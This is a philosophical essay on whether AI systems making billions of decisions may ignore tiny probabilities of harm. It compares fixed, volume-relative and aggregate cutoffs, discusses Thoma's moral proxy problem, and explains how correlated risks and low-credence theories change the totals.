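An agent can also keep the cutoff fixed and apply it to a whole policy. In this aggregate test, the agent estimates the probability that the harm happens at least once under the policy and compares that total with its risk budget. If the total is smaller, the agent ignores the harm in every decision. Otherwise it takes the harm into account in each decision at its real probability, however tiny. It may still take the risk, since a useful answer may justify a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death.

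Pruss's proposal to trim whole policies is a version of this idea. Razdan comes close to it when he separates grave but very unlikely accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown, from the agent's everyday decisions. He leaves those accidents to specialised safety analyses, in which people can use different cutoffs.

When every decision carries the same small chance of a harm, the aggregate test and a volume-relative cutoff give nearly the same answer, but they can differ when the chances are unequal. Suppose the budget is 1 in 100,000, and only 1,000 of a system's billion decisions carry any chance of a particular harm, at one in a billion each. The total chance is one in a million, so the system may ignore the harm under the aggregate test. Dividing the budget by all billion decisions gives a volume-relative cutoff of 10<sup>−14</sup>, so under that rule the system would have to consider the harm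 in each of the 1,000 cases. The aggregate test seems more sensible here, because the harm will almost certainly never happen.

In *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, Mintz-Woo (2016) objects to the political philosopher Simon Caney that judging whole policies hides differences between the acts they contain. (Mintz-Woo uses "probability discounting" to mean multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, so he is defending something like expected value.) Caney, who has greenhouse gas emissions in mind, argues that in some circumstances a practice with a high probability of violating people's rights is just as impermissible as one that certainly will.

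Mintz-Woo replies that driving also meets Caney's conditions, although few people think driving is impermissible. He adds that Caney's approach treats a practice in which each act adds a minute risk the same as one in which each act adds a much larger risk, if enough people take part to make the total risk high in both. The approach also gives no weight to the small benefits of each act, which can add up to a great deal.

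The objection would be strong if a high total were enough to forbid the policy, but in the aggregate test the total only determines whether the agent considers the harm at all. The agent can then weigh each act's own risk against its own benefits, as Mintz-Woo recommends.

### Splitting a risk into pieces

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore small probabilities reach different verdicts depending on how finely they divide the possibilities. Most of his examples concern people with absolute duties, for whom violating a duty is infinitely bad. They can act only if they may ignore the risk of violating one.

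Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test missiles, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 civilians inside, so he must not fire. Doris's missile also has a 0.004 chance of going astray, but it would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.002 chance of being hit, so Doris ignores both outcomes and fires. She could ignore a malfunction of any probability by dividing its outcomes finely enough.

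Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives an example in which one house in 10,000 has asbestos in the walls, half of them the blue kind and half the brown. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a picture can't ignore the chance of releasing asbestos, but he can ignore the chance of releasing each kind considered separately. The two kinds are equally dangerous, so the distinction shouldn't affect whether he drills.

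A billion separate decisions also divide a risk into small pieces, which suggests that the accumulation problem is a case of Barrington's problem spread over time. Barrington rejects an answer much like a volume-relative cutoff, in which the cutoff is lowered when there are more pieces. In his example, a third commander, Morris, has a missile with a risk of malfunction just under 0.003, low enough to ignore, so he is allowed to fire. Someone then offers him one of a large number of different prizes if the test succeeds. With enough prizes, the chance of each successful outcome falls below the cutoff, and Morris has no outcomes left to consider. If he lowers the cutoff far enough to consider the prizes, he has to consider the malfunction too, and then he is not allowed to fire, even though the prizes were supposed to make firing more attractive.

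A volume-relative cutoff has the same defect if it depends on every decision the system makes. Suppose a system has a budget of one in a million and faces a single decision with a 1 in 2 million chance of some harm, which it ignores. Then it takes on a billion spelling questions. The cutoff drops to about 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the system has to consider the harm, even though the spelling questions have nothing to do with it. To avoid this, the system should count only exposures, meaning decisions that carry a chance of that harm.

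The aggregate test does this automatically, because a decision with no chance of the harm adds nothing to the total. It also resembles a remedy Barrington suggests, which is to consider the overall probability that an act violates a duty instead of considering separately each state in which it does. For Doris that probability is 0.004, the same as for Boris, so neither could ignore it. The aggregate test extends the same sum over many decisions.

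But people can divide policies too. A developer could treat advice about each of 10,000 drugs as a separate policy. If the risk of a fatal mistake under each policy were just below a cutoff of one in a million, the developer could ignore a combined risk of almost 1%. To prevent this, the cutoff has to apply to the combined chance of the same kind of harm across all policies, and someone has to decide which harms are of the same kind. Harms from blue and brown asbestos plainly belong together, but it is harder to say whether a wrong dose and a missed diagnosis do.

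### Different cutoffs for different acts

Barrington also considers letting the cutoff vary from one act to another. In one example, you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate Leonard is at home. He sleeps at home one night a year, chosen at random, so the chance that he is home tonight is 1 in 365. With a cutoff of 1 in 350, you ignore that chance and play. Then a reliable billionaire offers you a bet in which you get $1 billion if Leonard is home and lose a cent if he isn't. This is an excellent bet, but if you ignore the chance that Leonard is home, you expect only to lose a cent.

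Barrington argues against using a lower cutoff for the bet than for the trumpet. In Barrington's example, there are two trumpets, and playing the gold one counts as accepting the bet. It would be absurd to refuse the gold trumpet. But if you ignore the chance that Leonard is home, you see only the lost cent, and if you consider it, you also have to consider the broken promise, which counts as infinitely bad.

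A cutoff based on exposures could also differ between the trumpet and the bet, since you might play every night but be offered the bet only once. The aggregate test at least avoids the worst result of the original cutoff. Someone who played every night of the year without checking on Leonard would ignore a chance of 1 in 365 each time, yet he would be certain to break his promise. Under the aggregate test, he has to take the promise seriously from the start.

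The test doesn't help someone who plays only once, because the total is still 1 in 365. But this example depends heavily on a very high cutoff and on breaking the promise being infinitely bad. If it is only finitely bad, you can take Leonard's presence into account and still take the gold trumpet, since the bet is worth about $2.7 million in expectation.

### Cheap precautions and severe harms

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson reject cutoffs altogether. Risk managers call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to ignore, and some set the cutoff by the background risks of everyday life. Martin Smith reports that Lundgren and Stefánsson, in *Against the de minimis principle* (2020), criticise this as arbitrary, because background risks vary with time and place and people don't always ignore them. The criticism applies to Buffon's cutoff and Borel's human scale, and lowering the cutoff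 as decisions multiply doesn't answer it, because someone still has to choose the risk budget.

Smith's own theory uses abnormality in place of probability. An event is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given the evidence. A fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy would need one, such as failed brakes. If a lottery decides whether an innocent person dies, the drawing of the marked ticket needs no special explanation, because it could just as easily have been drawn as any other. Smith thinks this is why we may ignore the risk of the accident but never the risk from the lottery, however many tickets it has. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, he answers three objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson, all of which also matter for cutoffs based on probability.

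The first objection is that a de minimis rule can permit an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If two options differ only in a state that the agent ignores, the agent treats them as equal. In Barrington's example, a clinician ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose bright pink and raises the risk a hundredfold, to 1 in 1 million. That is still below the cutoff, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

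Smith suggests breaking ties by full expected utility, including the ignored states, which would lead the clinician to choose the ordinary dose. This also helps with a case that Barrington uses against simpler repairs. Two brain implants are equally likely to cure a patient's depression and equally likely to paralyse her, but only one would still cure the depression if it paralysed her. Neither implant is at least as good as the other in every state, because they suit patients with different genes. As long as paralysis is only finitely bad, breaking the tie by expected utility favors the better implant.

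But a tie-breaker applies only when the options are otherwise equal, so if the pink dose were a cent cheaper, the clinician would have to prefer it. With 10 million patients, the pink dose should kill about ten people and save $100,000, while the ordinary dose has a 9.5% chance of killing anyone. For both doses, the chance of at least one death across all the patients is far above 1 in 500,000, so under the aggregate test the clinician considers the deaths and chooses the ordinary dose. With a fixed cutoff for each injection, the clinician would choose the pink dose all 10 million times. For a single patient, however, the aggregate test gives no better answer than the fixed cutoff.

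Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that a cutoff would let people ignore risks they can easily reduce, such as diseases with effective treatments. Smith answers that whether they may ignore such a risk depends on their evidence. He says someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a trip abroad. This seems right for one traveller, but it is less convincing for an AI system that advises a billion people, some of whom will have the disease without symptoms. A system with a fixed cutoff of one in a million could ignore a 1 in 2 million chance of harm in each of a billion replies, even if a simple filter would prevent all 500 expected cases.

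Measuring abnormality doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. In Smith's ranking system, the possibility that at least one of several things happens is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. A billion ten-mile drives would kill about 20 people at the rate given earlier. Yet if a death on any given drive is abnormal enough to ignore, a death on at least one of the billion seems to be too. Smith allows agents to use ordinary expected utility instead, though, so they needn't ignore that risk. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticised the theory partly on the grounds that risks add up. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) argues that a reinterpretation can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

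Smith rejects the remaining objection, that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks, however improbable. He imagines choosing between two grocery shops when the route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings. On that route he is very slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car and so, indirectly, to cause a nuclear war. If he considered this possibility, it could easily outweigh the prices and the length of the drive, which are what the decision should depend on. In Barrington's opposing example, a car would set off all the world's nuclear warheads if it hit anyone. You should probably not drive it to work, but if you ignore the chance of hitting someone, you will treat it like any other car.

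Neither a falling cutoff nor the aggregate test settles this disagreement, because both depend only on probabilities. A designer could assign smaller risk budgets to worse harms, but if the budget shrinks without limit as the stakes grow, the system will eventually be unable to ignore the mugger's claim. Like discounting in general, these approaches can leave an agent open to money pumps, which are series of trades that end in a sure loss.

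### The same reply from a clinic and a company

If the cutoff depends on the number of decisions, two organisations may have to judge the same act differently. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system for 1,000 replies and a large company uses the same system for a billion. Each reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death, and each organisation accepts a total risk of up to 1 in 10,000. The clinic may ignore the danger because its total risk is only one in a million, but the company should expect one death and must take the danger into account. A patient would face the same risk from a reply by either organisation and might wonder why only the company has to consider it.

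This is less strange given how much each could lose by ignoring the risk. The clinic would leave a millionth of an expected death out of its calculations, while the company would leave out a whole one. If both calculated expected value in full, they would agree about any precaution with the same cost and benefit per reply. They could still reasonably disagree about a safety filter that costs $1 million to build, since the company can spread the cost over a million times as many replies.

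A million clinics are a harder case. Together they would also send a billion replies and should expect one death, but each could ignore its share of the risk. The company could split itself into a million subsidiaries and gain the same permission without making anyone safer. A fixed cutoff of one in a million for each reply would treat them all alike, but only by letting all of them ignore the death. The aggregate test handles accumulation better than a fixed cutoff for each decision, and unlike a simple volume-relative cutoff, it isn't affected by harmless decisions. But it can't give a definite answer until someone decides whose replies to count together.

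## Whose decisions, over what period, count toward the total?

ChatGPT's decisions could number as few as ten or in the trillions, depending on which ones are counted. The count could cover one conversation, one person's lifetime of use, one version of the model, all of a developer's models or the whole industry, over a day, a year or a decade. The philosophers who proposed cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities seldom had to decide whose choices to count, because one person's choices plainly belong together and stop when the person dies.

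### How large the numbers are

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Earlier message counts show how quickly the volume can grow. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* gives 1 billion messages a day for December 2024, and the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion for mid-2025. By August 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending over 3 billion a day, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report that relays CNBC. A designer who set a fixed cutoff in December 2024 by assuming a billion messages a day would have underestimated the volume by a factor of three within eight months.

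The August figures come to about 4.3 messages a day for each weekly user. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 5 billion messages a day. The real number may be higher, because people tend to use the system more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a sample in which users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. But a fast-growing service always has many newcomers, who pull the average down.

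The table below uses the estimate of 5 billion replies a day, holds it constant and counts each reply as one decision. The last column gives the expected number of harms if each reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one.

| What someone counts | Replies (N) | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of ten replies | 10 | 0.00000001 |
| One user for a year | 1,600 | 0.0000016 |
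| One user for 60 years | 94,000 | 0.00009 |
| All of ChatGPT for a day | 5 billion | 5 |
| One model version that handles all of ChatGPT for six months | 900 billion | 900 |
| All of ChatGPT for a year | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| All of ChatGPT for a decade | 18 trillion | 18,000 |
| An industry three times as large, for a decade | 55 trillion | 55,000 |

The industry size in the last row is an assumption. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users and that Meta's assistant had more than a billion in autumn 2025. These monthly figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly ones.

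Suppose the risk budget is 1 in 1,000. Someone who counts one user's replies over 60 years may ignore the harm, since the total risk is only about 1 in 11,000. But someone who counts all users' replies for a single day should expect the harm to happen five times, and so must take it into account. They disagree even though they are judging the same replies and agree on how risky each one is.

### What counts as one decision

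A language model writes its replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. Each pick could count as a decision. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that its APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is more than 21.6 trillion a day, over 4,000 times the estimated number of ChatGPT messages, but it probably includes tokens the models read as well as those they write.

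For a chatbot, the reply seems the natural thing to count, because tokens are too small to be a useful unit. A reply that recommends 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5 may differ from the correct reply by a single token, but the patient acts on the whole reply.

Replies and conversations don't work well as units for counting decisions when the system is an agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's new agents, called Dots, which have their own cloud computer and browser, keep working after the conversation ends and hand some of the work to sub-agents. A single instruction to launch a website could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

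The number of users isn't enough to estimate how many such actions there are. ChatGPT Work and Codex, two OpenAI products that carry out tasks, have more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese portal 新浪网's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). If each user's agents took 1,000 actions a week, they would take 35 billion in total, about as many as all of ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI also sells the Decisions API, in which a model picks from preset options in a fraction of a second, according to the news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). A program that sorts someone's inbox could use it a thousand times in an afternoon.

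A sensible unit for setting a cutoff is the smallest choice that can lead to the harm without a further choice by the system. If an agent reads forty files and then deletes one, only the deletion counts toward the risk of losing data. Doing nothing can also count, as when a patient-monitoring system doesn't raise an alarm.

The unit matters much less in the aggregate test, because dividing a task into 1,000 tool calls doesn't change its total risk. With a fixed cutoff, a system that judges each call separately could make the same mistake as the driver who thinks about one mile at a time.

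### The moral proxy problem

Whose decisions count toward the total depends partly on whom the system acts for. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. She discusses self-driving cars, automated traders, nursebots and other machines that make decisions without continuous human input but aren't morally responsible for them. She therefore treats the machines as proxies that decide on behalf of some person or group.

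The machine might be a proxy for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, usually the user or whoever would have made the decision without the machine. Or it might be a proxy for a high-level agent, such as a designer, distributor or regulator, who can control the behavior of many machines at once. Unlike a driver, who thinks about one emergency at a time, a designer of self-driving cars has to consider every emergency that any of the cars will meet.

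Thoma argues that once risk is involved, the two can reach different conclusions even where machines don't affect one another. The right response to an emergency can then depend on whether somebody is thinking about one case or a thousand. Where machines do affect one another, the two may agree, because users may themselves want a common rule. For example, every car owner might choose a selfish safety setting, although all of them would prefer that everybody had an altruistic one.

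In Thoma's main example, a computerised rescue centre has one team and two accidents. Sending the team to the first accident would save one person for certain. Sending it to the second would give a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people in expectation, so a risk-neutral centre, which looks only at expected value, would choose it. She thinks many human dispatchers would choose the first, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They would be risk averse, meaning they would accept a lower expected value in return for less uncertainty.

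A designer might instead have to settle 100 such choices at once, all independent, with the same rule for each. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is about 0.04% (Thoma says it is below 0.5%). Insisting on the safe option now looks unreasonable, since it will almost certainly save fewer people. Thoma concludes that a proxy for the designer should be risk neutral in each choice, while a proxy for an individual dispatcher should sometimes be allowed to choose the safe option.

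Her second example, with smaller probabilities, is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such emergencies, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people, while changing lanes would kill about 200.

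In Thoma's examples, two people face different problems, so neither is being inconsistent. The economist Paul Samuelson, by contrast, studied individuals who turn down a single favorable bet but accept a long series of the same bet, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. According to Thoma, engineers already side with the designer, usually without saying so, because their standard method is to give a machine a numerical measure of success and have it maximize the expected score.

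### What the argument implies for small probabilities

An agent that ignores small probabilities departs from expected value, so Thoma's argument could rule out cutoffs for systems that serve many people, but only if they make enough decisions for the averages to be reliable. In another version of Thoma's rescue case, the chance of saving three people is only 34%. Going to the second accident is still better in expectation, by 1.02 lives to 1. Over 100 choices, though, always going there has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe rule does, and that chance falls to 1% only after about 27,000 choices. A company that supplies every city might face that many, though a single city's rescue centre might never do so.

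The same point applies with more force to long shots. Suppose the second option has a 1 in 2 billion chance of saving 3 billion people, so the expected number saved is still 1.5. Over 100 choices, the safe rule saves 100 people, while the long shot has only a 1 in 20 million chance of ever saving anyone. The risk-neutral rule will almost certainly do worse in this case. So the argument gives a designer good reason to take a small probability seriously when the outcome is likely to occur at least once among the decisions counted, but no reason when it almost certainly won't. A volume-relative cutoff draws roughly this distinction, provided that the chances are independent, as Thoma assumes.

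A single user can also face a risk often enough for the total to matter. Thoma notes that low-level agents who face a risky choice very often may also have reason to be risk neutral about it. Her examples are emergencies that most people will never face, but someone who sends an AI system 94,000 messages over a lifetime is more like a driver who decides on every trip whether to wear a seatbelt.

### Costs of each answer

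Thoma doesn't claim that we should always adopt the designer's point of view. It would be unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of machines. Users are also closer to what happens, since they may see the accident, remember it or die in it. And if reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, a liberal society has some reason to let each person decide. The designer's approach would give companies and governments control over choices that used to belong to individuals. Half of the time, a rescue centre that followed it would also save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain.

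Siding with the user also has drawbacks, since more people will almost certainly die overall and designers would have to disregard consequences they can foresee. Luck also partly determines which cars ever meet an emergency, which is a reason not to place all the responsibility on the unlucky owners. Thoma doesn't think sharing responsibility between users and designers avoids the choice, because somebody still has to decide whether the problem is one emergency or many before anyone can solve it.

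A reader of Thoma's blog post on the subject raised another difficulty for siding with the user. If a reasonable person could go to either accident, a designer can't work out which choice to program by thinking about one person's choice. In her paper, Thoma mentions two ways around this. Users could set the machine's attitude to risk themselves, or designers could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, on the principle that we should be careful with other people's lives. In the blog post, Thoma writes that the right answer isn't obvious to her and may vary with the context.

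The case for using the designer's count seems stronger for the narrower question of what to ignore than in the rescue example, because the user gives up so little. Suppose a reply has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death, and a life is valued at $10 million for illustration. Counting the risk at its real size then justifies spending at most a cent per reply on prevention, so a user who would rather ignore the risk loses no more than that. But if the system ignores the risk for everyone, about five people a day will die, and a precaution costing a fraction of a cent per reply might have saved them.

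### Agents that copy their users

Many people may still want an agent that acts as they would. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses this kind of agent. It focuses on risk aversion that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but it also counts refusing to consider very improbable outcomes as a form of risk aversion. An agent might therefore copy its user's cutoff for ignoring small probabilities.

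The papers contrast proxy agents with off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant should when writing emails in someone's name. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or limits to get good results, and users choose among the tools on offer. This is like choosing a retirement fund from a broker who may offer portfolios with 30%, 60% or 80% in stocks, but none with 100%.

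Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe several arrangements in between. An agent could copy its user within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or follow attitudes common in the user's demographic group. A developer could also set different attitudes for different tasks, so that an agent handling investments is more cautious than one booking restaurants.

Copying the user's attitude to risk makes most sense in the restaurant case. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would rather book the mediocre place. Their agents should presumably follow these preferences, since only Nate and Kate risk going hungry.

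Copying a user's attitude to risk makes less sense when the risk falls on other people. An autonomous car, as the papers point out, shouldn't copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the limit. Copying cutoffs raises another problem. Experiments show that most people are risk averse to some degree (between 56% and 81% of participants in various conditions of one well-known study), but when people treat low probabilities unusually, it is hard to tell whether they are expressing an attitude or making a mistake. Gibbon raised the same doubt about Buffon's untroubled man of 56. An agent that copied a user's neglect of small chances might only be copying a mistake, and it could repeat it far more often than the user would.

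Copying a user's attitude to risk may not serve the user. Someone who always picks the safest investment will very probably retire with less money than someone who accepts some risk. Cautious people may therefore want each investment to be safe but also want the larger sum that a series of riskier investments would probably produce. A developer who wants to defer to them still has to decide how many of their choices to consider together.

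### Counting what someone controls

Two car crashes from 2016, which Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, suggest a way to decide whose choices belong together. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode, which the person inside was supposed to supervise, hit a truck. In the other, a Google car hit a bus, and Google monitored the car's performance and updated its software. Nyholm holds that it can make sense to blame the human user in the first case but Google in the second, since responsibility depends on who supervises and controls the car.

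By the same reasoning, each party should count all the decisions governed by a rule it can change. A user who tells an agent to make payments without asking has set a rule for that user's payments. A company that puts a chatbot on its website has set a rule for its customers. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund its chatbot had promised, even though the refund was against the airline's policy. The developer of the underlying model sets rules that affect all of these people, so it should count the decisions made for all of them.

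Applying a cutoff to a whole policy has a practical meaning for a model that answers messages. The model usually can't tell which of the many possible senders is asking, so its way of answering is in effect a single policy for all of them. If one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt somebody, and 10 million people send the message, the developer should expect ten such cases, even though each reply looks harmless.

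An AI agent's actions still count toward the developer's total when users approve them. According to Shivam, people who use Dots can require the agent to ask before it takes certain actions. This gives the user control over a particular payment or email. But each user sees only a few requests, and only the developer can find out that one approval in a million leads to the same kind of accident.

### How often the budget starts again

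A risk budget has to specify a period. If a developer allows itself a total ignored risk of 1 in 1,000, the limit for a decade is 0.1% if the budget covers the whole decade, but about 1% if it renews every year. If it renews every day, the ignored risk could reach 31% in a year and 97% in a decade. Buffon's choice of a single day has the same problem. A longer period isn't automatically stricter, because a developer can pair it with a larger budget.

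It seems wrong to count decisions that the system has already made, because the risk from them is over. If only future decisions count, the total shrinks as a model approaches retirement, and in its last week the system could start to ignore a harm that it had taken seriously until then. The total ignored risk would still stay within the budget, because the system starts to ignore the harm only when the risk from all its remaining decisions is within the budget. This reasoning fails if a new model takes over the same work with the same risk, because the decisions then continue after the first model retires.

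### Manipulating the count

If each model version has its own risk budget, a developer could get around the limit by renaming its models. Suppose each of ChatGPT's replies has a one in a quadrillion (10<sup>−15</sup>) chance of contributing to some disaster, and the budget is 1 in 1,000 for each version. A version that handled 5 billion replies a day for a year would have a total risk of about 1 in 550, so the developer could not ignore it. If the developer released a new version every month, each would have a risk of about 1 in 6,600, and the developer could ignore the risk from every version, even though the total over the year would be the same. To prevent this, the count has to carry over from one version to the next, unless the new version has actually removed the risk.

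The number of agents is just as easy to change. Thoma cites the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who says that where one artificial agent ends and another begins is a question of "identity design". One large agent, a million personal ones or a thousand sub-agents that each exist for a minute could do the same work. If each agent had its own budget, the developer could multiply the total by creating more agents.

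A developer could also get around a cutoff by changing how it counts actions. Splitting a risky task into smaller decisions works against a fixed cutoff, but if the cutoff is inversely proportional to the number of decisions, counting several actions as one sometimes works better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls to complete a task, and only one of them could destroy a customer's records. Counting the whole task as one decision makes N a thousand times smaller and the cutoff a thousand times higher, but the dangerous call is still just as likely to destroy the records.

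Outsiders could also manipulate the cutoff. If every message lowered it, someone could send a billion pointless messages until the system had to consider the promises of Pascal's mugger. Counting only exposures would solve this problem, as it does for the spelling questions in the previous section, but neither that rule nor the aggregate test would prevent a developer from starting a new total under a new name.

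A defensible rule would therefore fix in advance who is counting, over what period and for which harm, and keep those choices the same when the developer renames a model or reorganises its agents. It would also need more specific data than the user and message totals that companies announce, since most messages carry no chance of any given harm. If UNU's figures still hold, about one message in ten involves tutoring, so a harm that could arise only in tutoring could arise in about 500 million of the 5 billion messages sent each day. Developers could collect such data, as OpenAI already uses an automatic classifier to sort messages into 53 categories for its research on how people use ChatGPT. Sorting messages by the harm they could lead to would be harder, and an outside auditor would have to check the categories, because a developer could shrink a total by defining them narrowly.

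No single developer can sensibly count the whole industry's decisions, because it can't change how its rivals' models behave. But a regulator could count them all and divide one budget among developers in proportion to their exposures. A company with 1% of the exposures would get 1% of the budget, and it would gain nothing by splitting itself into a million subsidiaries, because they would have to share that 1%. The million clinics from the previous section could no longer each ignore their part of an expected death, because they would share one budget. However, a developer's share would shrink as the rest of the industry grew, and a small clinic might have to consider a danger only because other people had started using AI systems.

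## Which small probabilities add up across decisions, and which do not?

After settling whose decisions to count, a developer still has to work out how the outcomes of those decisions are connected. A billion decisions that each carry a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a death will probably cause at least one if the risks are independent, but if they all depend on the same unknown fact, the chance of any death stays at about one in a billion.

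### Separate chances and shared facts

Someone who crosses a road every day without looking takes a separate risk each time, because yesterday's traffic doesn't affect whether a car is coming today. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk of an accident at very roughly 8 in a million per crossing. Over 60 years of daily crossings, that comes to about a 16% chance of at least one accident.

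The small probability in Pascal's mugging doesn't add up across decisions, because the mugger has magical powers either every time or never. Even if a googolplex people paid him, as Kosonen imagines, the chance that any of them would get the happy days he promises would still be tiny.

Suppose an AI system makes a billion decisions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of some harm. If the chances are independent, the probability that the harm happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the number of decisions grows. If every decision depends entirely on the same unknown fact, the harm happens either every time or never, so the probability that it happens at all stays at one in a billion however many decisions the system makes.

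The expected number of occurrences is one in both cases. If the chances are independent, the harm will probably happen a few times or not at all. If they all depend on one shared fact, there is a tiny chance that the harm happens a billion times. If each occurrence is equally bad, an agent who maximises expected value has no reason to treat the two cases differently, but an agent who ignores small probabilities does.

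One argument for fanaticism, which Kosonen quotes from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, is that how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of countless agents, and if enough of them take long shots, some will pay off. Kosonen replies that this last step holds only if the chances are sufficiently independent.

### A shared defect with independent noise

Many real risks fall between these extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden defect. If it has the defect, each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. If it doesn't, each reply still has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one through bad luck. The risk from a single reply is 0.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup> + 0.999 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is almost exactly one in a billion. Over N replies, the probability of at least one death is

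0.001 × [1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>N</sup>] + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 10<sup>−12</sup>)<sup>N</sup>].

| Replies (N) | Independent chances | Shared defect plus noise | One shared fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | one in a billion | one in a billion |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.063% | one in a billion |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.11% | one in a billion |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.2% | one in a billion |
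| 1 trillion | practically 100% | 63% | one in a billion |

In the mixed case, the probability of a death rises at first and then levels off near 0.1%, which is roughly the probability that the model is defective. It levels off because a defective model would almost certainly have killed somebody by then. It rises again when there are so many replies that chance alone is likely to cause a death.

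The table also shows a weakness in the aggregate test. With a risk budget of 1%, a system that sends a billion replies may ignore the danger in the mixed case but not in the independent one, although each has about one expected death. In the mixed case, that expected death comes mostly from a 0.1% chance of about a thousand deaths. The test measures only the probability that the harm will happen at least once, not how many people would die together. A developer could deal with this by treating a thousand deaths as a separate outcome with a smaller budget.

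### Chances and credences

Rethink Priorities distinguishes low objective chances from low credences about how the world is. At a well-regulated casino, you know that the roulette wheel has an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red. At an unfamiliar casino, you might think there is a 50% chance that the wheel is fair and a 50% chance that it always lands on black. Your credence in red on the next spin is then 0.5 × 18/38 + 0.5 × 0, or about 24%.

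If you treated 24% as an independent chance of red on each spin, you would calculate a 93% probability of at least one red in ten spins. The correct figure is just under 50%, because a fair wheel will almost certainly land on red within ten spins but a rigged one never will. More spins can't raise the probability above 50%.

According to Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar distinction between Pascal's mugging and an asteroid case much like Kosonen's. He thinks it is permissible to ignore the small probability in the mugger's case, where we doubt that paying could help at all, but not in the asteroid case, where we know how each attempt to stop the asteroid could help.

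So low chances tend to add up across decisions, while low credences about how the world works tend not to. This is only a rough guide, because what matters is how many separate facts the decisions depend on. In the earlier example where one house in 10,000 has asbestos, no chance is involved once you pick a house. But a builder who drills into 10,000 houses picked at random has a 63% probability of releasing asbestos in at least one of them, because whether each house has asbestos is a separate fact. Conversely, a developer could use a single random draw to decide which version of a model to give all its users. The draw is a matter of chance, but making more decisions that depend on it doesn't repeat the draw.

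### Low-credence moral theories

If a moral theory is true, it is true for every decision it covers. Suppose an AI system writes a billion polite letters, each containing a white lie, and assigns a probability of one in a billion to a theory on which every lie is as bad as a killing. Either all the lies are that bad or none are, so the probability that at least one is that bad is still one in a billion, the same as for a system that writes a single letter.

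A volume-relative cutoff gives a strange result here. With a risk budget of 1 in 1,000, the cutoff for a billion decisions is 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the system must consider the theory in every letter. Under the aggregate test, the system may ignore the theory because the total probability is far below the budget.

The aggregate test seems right about this. Repetition can make a remote accident likely, but writing a billion letters doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true. More is at stake if it is true, but obeying it also means writing a billion awkward letters that almost certainly do no good. Someone could still argue that the higher stakes call for a lower cutoff, but that argument doesn't depend on the number of decisions, and it would also support paying Pascal's mugger.

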